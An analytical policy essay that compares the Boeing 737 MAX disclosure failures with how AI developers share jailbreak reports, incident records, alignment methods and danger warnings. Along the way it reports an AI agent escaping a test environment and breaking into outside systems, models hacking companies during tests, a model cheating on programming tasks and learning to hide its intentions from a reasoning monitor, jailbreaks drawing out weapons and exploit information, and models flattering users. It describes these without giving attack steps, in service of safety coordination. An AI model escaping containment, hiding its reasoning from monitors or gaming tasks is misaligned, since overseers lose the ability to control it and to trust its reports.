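The sensor alert was supposed to be standard equipment, but a software error made it work only on planes with an optional display that most airlines did not buy. Boeing planned to fix the error in 2020, and drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it. In August 2018, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert was meant to work, without mentioning that it did not work on Lion Air's planes.

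Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's first bulletin to pilots did not name MCAS. The FAA mentioned MCAS in a draft of its own emergency directive, then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, 12 days after the crash, when they asked about it.

Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out was that it expected pilots to deal with a malfunction without knowing its cause. On the flight from Denpasar, cutting power to the stabiliser did save the plane. After the crash, Boeing maintained that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. But the Denpasar crew recovered only with a third pilot's help, and Boeing should have known from its own simulator test that two pilots might not react in time.

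Part of the problem was that information did not reach decision-makers within Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS in 2016. He told the committee's staff that he had not known it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced that result in the simulator. Decision-makers could not share what they did not know, although the engineers who did know could have told the FAA.

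### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Simulator sessions are expensive, and an airline that needed them would have had less reason to choose the MAX over the A320neo. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing announced that these pilots would not need a simulator course.

Boeing had also, in effect, promised Southwest Airlines that pilots wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order in early 2017 and options on another 191, so the penalty could have reached $391 million.

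A company that believed its product was safe could easily have judged the penalty too high. If two crashes and a grounding would cost Boeing $20 billion (an invented figure), accepting the penalty would be worthwhile only if simulator training reduced the chance of that outcome by at least about two percentage points, ignoring any lost sales. Boeing's managers probably thought the whole risk was much smaller than that. They were wrong, and the contract gave them a reason not to examine the risk too closely.

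In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote about a simulator training requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later persuaded at least one foreign airline not to train its pilots in simulators.

Boeing was withholding information from regulators and customers, through whom competitors often learn about each other's mistakes. It had not decided to keep a safety method from Airbus, though, and Airbus might have learned little of use from what Boeing withheld.

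### How the lesson spread afterwards

Aviation eventually learned from the crashes. Regulators including those of China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Indonesian investigators published their final report that October, and Ethiopian investigators published an interim one in March 2020, so Airbus or any other manufacturer could read how MCAS had failed without Boeing's permission. The NTSB also examined the more general problem of what designers assume about how pilots will cope with several alarms at once.

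Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. One strength of aviation is that investigators can publish a company's mistakes even if it wants them kept secret, and regulators can ground its aircraft until it has fixed them.

But this process begins only after an accident, and here it was too slow to prevent a second one. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came 132 days after the first.

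Certification is meant to catch such problems earlier, but a regulator can check only what it knows about. After the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA review drafted in February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, and argued that manufacturers should have to disclose results like the test pilot's. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA more safety-critical information.

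### AI developers as manufacturers

In most respects an AI developer is more like Boeing than like an airline. It designs the product, tests it before release and writes the documentation its customers rely on. It may also be racing a competitor, and a bad test result can delay a release or make the product harder to sell.

A business that builds a service on somebody else's model is more like an airline. It sees failures but often can't tell what caused them. Lion Air's pilots could not have reported a fault in MCAS by name, because nobody had told them it existed. Pooling such businesses' incident records would help reveal patterns, but explaining those patterns would often require knowledge only the developer has.

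The comparison is inexact because many AI developers also run their models themselves, so they can see failures in everyday use, as an airline can. A developer could therefore share incident records while keeping its test results and training methods private.

AI developers could also buy some protection from an outside supplier, as airlines did from Sundstrand. A company that does not train frontier models would gain by selling the same safeguard to all the developers that do. This could work for a filter that checks users' requests to a model. It would be harder for an alignment technique that has to be part of training, because the supplier would need access to work that developers guard closely.

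## Reporting flaws across AI developers

People find ways around an AI model's safeguards, however well a company builds them. These jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. Whoever finds one faces much the same problem Dan Kaminsky did with the DNS flaw in 2008, because many competitors need to hear about it before the public does. Software makers have a routine for this, but AI developers have built only parts of one.

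### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Many products run on the same underlying model, so one weakness can turn up in dozens of them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Models that different companies trained separately can also share a weakness, probably because developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

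A software engineer can often fix a flaw by changing some code and then confirm that the attack fails. An AI developer may have to retrain the model, redesign it or narrow its stated purpose, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). The flaw can also come back in the next version.

Even a good fix may not work every time. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop one reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also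 blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the fix inconveniences honest customers, as the Meltdown patches did by slowing their computers.

It is also harder to say what counts as a flaw. A simple way to get any email past a spam filter is a flaw, but a single missed email is an ordinary mistake, and the filter's maker learns little from hearing about it. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so the same answer can be a flaw in one company's model and acceptable in another's. They contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with a long description of its intended behaviour, with a model from the French company Mistral, which came with a sparse description and was meant for other firms to adapt. The same report could be valid for Meta and out of scope for Mistral.

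### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and in June 2026 this took a major model offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July.

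*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis of the case by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute in late June. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale.

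### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for such reports. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides into three categories:

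- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says whether Amazon used this channel for its Fable 5 report.

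Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This limit should reduce the competitive advantage that a sharer gives up (A in the first section's inequality), but it would be hard to enforce because a company can't see what its rival's engineers do with a file of jailbreaks.

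In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. In May the forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

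Outsiders can check almost none of this. The update doesn't include how many reports members sent, whether all six contributed, or how quickly members fixed any flaws, and it gives no example of a flaw that one company fixed because a rival had reported it. Members need confidentiality to share jailbreaks at all, but they could publish a yearly count of reports and the median time to a fix without revealing any jailbreak. NASA publishes how many reports pilots send it, and Project Zero lists, by vendor, the flaws it has reported that are overdue for a fix.

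There is little independent evidence, and it is less encouraging. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The survey drew on reporting forms and consultations with experts in the summer of 2025, so it could have missed confidential exchanges within the forum.

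The forum also leaves out some important developers, including SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In February the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and three months later it was still working on this. Until it succeeds, a report of a jailbreak that works on every leading model may reach only the six members.

### What outside researchers run into

Researchers who don't work for a member company have to approach each developer separately. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how badly this works. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both know the existing channels well and would benefit from better ones.

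In August 2026, by their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. SpaceXAI gave an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

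Google prefers that users report jailbreaks through the buttons inside its products because, it has said, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This makes some sense for everyday failures, because a developer can learn more from thousands of bad answers than from one, much as with missed spam. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the method that produced it. Google doesn't promise to act on these reports either. Its approach therefore seems adequate for a single offensive answer but not for a universal jailbreak.

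OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks but require participants to keep them confidential. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

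Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak could help someone extract weapons information from every model that hasn't been fixed, and nobody can take that information back. But confidentiality agreements may keep the jailbreak from rival developers. Suppose a researcher finds one that works on five companies' models and submits it to the first company's bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the researcher may then warn the other four. They propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but allow the researcher to inform governments and other affected developers, and to publish a general account after a fix or a reasonable delay.

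The companies also grade the reports themselves, with rubrics they don't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has an obvious reason to give a successful jailbreak a low score, which saves it money and embarrassment. Gleave has many personal contacts at the developers. In his experience, the developers listen but dispute the severity of the flaws and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper want published rubrics and an appeal to an independent expert.

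### Anthropic's open programme and the severity scale

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it started after the Fable 5 shutdown, is far more open.

| | Biological jailbreak bounty | Cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
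| Publishing the finding | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The government had just taken Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic urgently needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing supports their explanation. A better reason to treat the two subjects differently is that a company can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. That justifies hiding the instructions, but not forbidding a private warning to another developer.

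The shutdown also prompted Anthropic to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
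- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The answers add up to a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

The first question makes the score depend on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. By this logic, if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of its rivals' models score lower. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix most urgently, but it could let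 the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

It would also suit Anthropic in the Fable 5 case, since a jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models can already find would score near zero. CNAS proposes a similar set of questions but wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to run the process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. This testing is probably the most useful part of the proposal for competitors, because it would show which other companies had the same flaw. But the companies would have to trust the NSA, which also breaks into computers and might find a working jailbreak useful.

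### Three plans borrowed from software

Researchers have proposed several ways to adapt coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI. Cattell and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each developer publish a full description of what its system should and shouldn't do. Anyone could then submit inputs and outputs that violate it. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the developer's confidential data if necessary. Automatic tests would keep checking whether a fixed flaw had returned. The plan deals well with disagreement over what counts as a flaw, but it sends each report to only one developer.

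In 2025 Longpre and Appel, with 32 co-authors, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each flaw report to every affected company. Whoever found the flaw would fill in a standard report, including how often the bad behaviour occurs. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set an embargo and handle requests to extend it. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, because many companies' terms of use could otherwise be read as forbidding the research.

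Some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a working version of the reporting stage, on 1 July 2026. Before then, a conscientious finder might have spent a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required questions. It suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and the finder decides. One option is CERT/CC, which has long acted as a go-between for the software industry. Its specialists can look for the same weakness in other products and arrange disclosure with their makers.

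| Step in software disclosure | Coordinated flaw disclosure (2024) | Disclosure Coordination Center (2025) | FLARE-AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | To the developer, with example inputs and outputs | To the centre, on a standard form | One form for many recipients |
| Confirm it | Developer decides, with appeal to an independent panel | The report states how often the flaw appears | Each recipient checks for itself |
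| Find other affected companies | One developer at a time | The centre does it | Software suggests them, and CERT/CC can look for more |
| Agree on an embargo | Left mostly to the developer and the finder | The centre sets it for sensitive flaws | CERT/CC can arrange it |
| Publish | A catalogue like the one for software flaws | After a delay | CERT/CC can issue a public notice |

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, which is encouraging, but giving advice is a much smaller commitment than responding to reports. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

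The US government opened its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It coordinates fixes for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, not for flaws in the models.

### Liability and a neutral clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would go further than FLARE-AI. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one public scale, tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish figures on how long each company took to fix its models. The developers would pay for the bounties.

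Developers may resist flaw reports because they fear lawsuits. If a company has been warned in writing that its model can help build a weapon, a victim's lawyer can use the warning to argue that the company was negligent. Legal scholars pointed out in 2024 that this gives developers a reason not to document risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that it also explains some of the unanswered emails, but they have no direct evidence, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an understaffed safety team. In the first section's inequality, this fear adds to c, the legal and practical cost of sharing. For jailbreaks, c may matter more than A, which is small for most shared flaws.

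A clearinghouse would at first increase developers' legal exposure, because it would keep a dated record of who knew what. But that record would also make ignoring a warning riskier than acting on it, which is good for the public. A sensible compromise would be a law that stops plaintiffs from using a report against a developer that fixed the flaw before the embargo ended, but lets them use it against a developer that did nothing. Companies would then have a reason to join the clearinghouse and to fix flaws quickly.

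The other serious objection is that a central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing nothing by default, but somebody has to keep the reports to notice when several describe the same weakness. CERT/CC is a good candidate because it has handled secrets of this kind for decades with few leaks, and it doesn't sell an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum already has the developers' trust, but outsiders would have little reason to believe its figures.

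### Incident reports on the aviation pattern

Incident records can be useful even before anyone understands the flaw behind them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Either company could have treated its own case as a freak accident, but the two cases together suggest a weakness in how the industry tests its models.

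On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary reporting system. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) says the system was modeled on aviation's safety reporting. Companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers could report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST. The agency would look for causes and publish incidents in an open database, without naming those affected unless they agreed. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

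The resemblance to ASRS, the system NASA runs for pilots, is limited. Pilots trust NASA because it can't punish them, but under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), NIST would also have to tell the Attorney General about companies that release a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it. The section on incident reports protects trade secrets and exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, but unlike the ASRS rules, it doesn't stop a regulator from acting on a report. A later section does bar lawsuits over sharing information about foreign threats, so Congress could easily extend similar protection to incidents.

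Anyone filing a report would also have to decide what counts as an incident, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no agreed definition. The bill covers events that "materially" increase the risk of a system endangering life, health, property or the environment, and gives NIST 180 days to publish examples. A pilot usually knows when they have flown at the wrong altitude, but a developer whose model behaved oddly in a test may not know whether the risk has increased.

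State laws that make reporting compulsory help rival developers much less than Warner's database, which they could at least read. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws concern serious events, so developers would not normally have to report a jailbreak that a researcher found and nobody misused. California's office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, which might reveal a trend but would be too late and too vague to help another developer fix a particular flaw.

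Compulsory reporting could reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its May brief that companies will tell each other less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. The forum's members would prefer fewer duties, but aviation's experience supports their warning, since pilots stayed silent in 1975 when the FAA asked them to report to it directly. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by stating that telling another developer about a flaw doesn't by itself create a duty to report it to the state.

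## How alignment methods and danger warnings pass between AI developers

A developer has more reason to withhold an alignment method than a jailbreak report, because the report helps a rival repair its model while the method may help the rival build a better one. Still, several well-known alignment methods reached competitors within a few years, mainly because the companies that developed them published papers.

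### Three methods that spread

Most chatbots learn to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in June 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

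In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a language model trained this way. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model more than 100 times as large. Anthropic published its own version that April, along with a set of human comparisons that anyone could use. DeepMind followed in September with a chatbot called Sparrow, and Meta used the method for Llama 2 in July 2023. Three competitors had therefore used the method within about 18 months of InstructGPT, which came almost five years after the first paper.

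Some of the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper took their expertise to rival companies. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, moved to OpenAI and then, in May 2024, to Anthropic. Even when a confidentiality agreement stops employees from taking documents, they can still remember which approaches worked. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay based partly on conversations with staff, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

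In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of the human comparisons of a model's answers with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and an AI model does much of the comparing. A year later, Google wrote in its technical report on the first Gemini models that Constitutional AI had loosely inspired part of their safety training, which used Google's content policies as the principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI borrowed the idea.

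The third method is to monitor what a model writes while it works through a problem. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a weaker model could read a stronger model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI also found that penalising the stronger model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a paper urging developers to keep written reasoning readable. The paper is evidence that they agreed on the danger, but it doesn't establish that every company uses such monitors or avoids penalising models for suspicious reasoning.

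These cases probably make sharing look more common than it is, because outsiders can't trace a method that its inventor kept secret.

### Whether a method works on another company's model

A company that adopts a published alignment method still has to collect its own comparisons or write its own principles, and its model may behave quite differently from the publisher's. Anthropic and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. In many scenarios, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently from one another, and so did models from the same company. Some of the written principles were contradictory or ambiguous, and a rival that copied them would have the same problems.

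A company can use the same monitor to check the reasoning of almost any model that writes it out. But the monitor is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which depends on how the model's developer trained it.

A developer therefore can't assume that a method will work as well on a rival's model as on its own. If it works less well, Δp, the fall in the rival's accident probability in the first section's inequality, is smaller. Somebody has to try the method on the rival's model to find out how much smaller.

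### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Neither company needed access to the other's training methods. Both published their results on 27 August.

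| Test | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the user | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

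Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Claude models were more cautious but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

Reasoning models generally did best in these results, but Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't. A developer that added reasoning to its model because this had made o3 safer might therefore not have got the same benefit.

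The scores don't give a fair ranking. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to make particular models fail, so the tests could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Errors by the automatic grader also affected some of the jailbreak results.

It is unclear how much either company changed as a result. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic had found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities. It had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out, and it credited its own training technique for part of that model's improvement on misuse. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, including tests of whistleblowing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic hoped the exercise would help establish best practices for such tests. That October, Anthropic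 released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this kind of testing, so other developers could use the approach without negotiating with the company.

Cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic was fragile. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly. In 2026 the companies nearly agreed to test each other's models again, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the story, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access only to the other's released models and would have promised to keep none of the other's data.

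Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles. A tester could use the rival model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and a competitor's written warning could be expensive in court if the developer released the model anyway. Both are plausible, but he has no inside evidence. Excluding unreleased models would have made the tests less useful, because problems are easiest to fix before customers depend on the model.

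### What companies keep inside

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models.

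Accounts differ on how openly OpenAI shares its safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites Leo Gao, a researcher there, as saying the company published most of its work on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Gao and French-Owen could both be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work, such as preventing abuse and weapons development.

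According to the essay, two Anthropic researchers said that staff were largely free to publish. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. This is encouraging, but they were describing their own employer, and their comments did not cover what outsiders may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

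Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that AI companies, rather than universities, increasingly do safety work. Secrecy therefore matters more, because outside researchers who don't know what the companies have already tried may repeat it, or may neglect a problem, wrongly assuming the companies are working on it.

### Reasons to withhold a method

Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure to prepare the next model may not have the time. But a company can also have commercial reasons to keep a method secret.

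Training from human feedback is the clearest example of a safety method that also made a product better. It began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay for. A company that shared a comparable method today would be helping its competitors build better products as well as safer ones.

Reliability also helps a firm compete, so sharing a safety method can lower the sharer's profit. Tsoy models firms that build competing products on a language model and bear the cost of its mistakes. Each firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs rise. Suppose two such firms sell close substitutes and have the same costs, and one gives the other a safety method that cuts the recipient's costs by a third. With invented but reasonable numbers, the sharer's profit falls by about 18%. The model covers everyday errors, such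 as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

A 2025 interview study led by Sandhaus found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. US airlines, by contrast, pool their incident records.

A company may also keep quiet about a method it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why the company doesn't use it. Fear of similar embarrassment discourages papers that describe a problem without a solution. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said such papers were much harder to publish.

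Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how a safeguard works may help an attacker get past it. AI models also learn from text on the internet, so a paper about how researchers catch deceptive models could end up in the training data of the models they want to catch. These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but they rarely justify hiding a method's general idea from another developer's safety team.

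The main reply to the commercial arguments against sharing is that a catastrophe at one company would harm all of them. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, an invented figure, and a catastrophe at a competitor would wipe out that value. If sharing a method with the competitor lowered the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, sharing it would be worth $500 million to the company. That would easily justify giving up a $50 million advantage, but perhaps not one worth several billion. The company's managers would also have to take the catastrophe seriously and believe that the competitor would use the method.

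### Ding's model of danger warnings

A developer can withhold warnings of a danger as well as methods for preventing it. If a company warns that its unreleased model can break into computers, defenders can prepare, but competitors also learn that the company may be ahead of them, and they may speed up their own research. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing as a warning that also advertised a technical advance.

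Ding can't show that the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But he cites OpenAI's own account of a separate case, in which it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

His model has two laboratories. The first may find proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone from which the rival could still catch up. It then chooses whether to issue a public warning, which proves the danger but doesn't directly reveal whether its research is advanced. The rival sees whether there is a warning and decides whether to speed up.

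The first laboratory reports the danger if

**k < b − Kx**

where

- **k** is the cost of preparing the report, such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers;
- **b** is the benefit of reporting, which includes the laboratory's own protection from an accident and any outside reward;
- **K** is what it loses if the rival speeds up;
- **x** is the probability that a warning makes the rival speed up.

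An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so its K is larger and it stays silent more often. In Ding's example, K is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, and k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, and it loses 6 either way, including the added risk of an accident. Speeding up therefore breaks even when the rival thinks there is a 60% chance the sender is advanced.

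If b is 3.3 and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, an advanced laboratory reports when its cost is below 3.3 − 1.5 = 1.8, which happens 15% of the time. Any other laboratory reports when its cost is below 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8, which happens 23.3% of the time. Since 70% of the laboratories are advanced, 10.5% of dangerous findings lead to a warning from an advanced laboratory (0.7 × 15%) and 7% to a warning from another one (0.3 × 23.3%). A warning therefore has a 10.5/17.5 = 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which is the rival's break-even point.

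This outcome is stable. If the rival sped up more often, more of the advanced laboratories would keep quiet, and the rival would no longer gain by chasing the remaining senders. If it sped up less often, more of the advanced laboratories would report, and the rival would want to chase every warning. With these numbers, x equals b/6.6, up to a maximum of 1.

A subsidy for warnings raises b. It produces more warnings, but the rival also speeds up in response to a larger share of them. Ding assumes that a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders prepare, and that a rival speeding up raises it by 4. At b = 3.3, the rival speeds up after half of warnings, so a warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average (3 − 0.5 × 4). At b = 6.6, the rival always speeds up, and each warning raises the risk by 1 point.

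Suppose a laboratory can instead warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't see. The private report reaches fewer defenders, so its benefit falls to 3.05. An advanced laboratory will now warn publicly only if the extra benefit of 0.25 is at least as large as its expected loss from pursuit, 3x. So x can't be more than about 8%. Above that, every advanced laboratory would use the private channel, and the rival would have no reason to chase public warnings.

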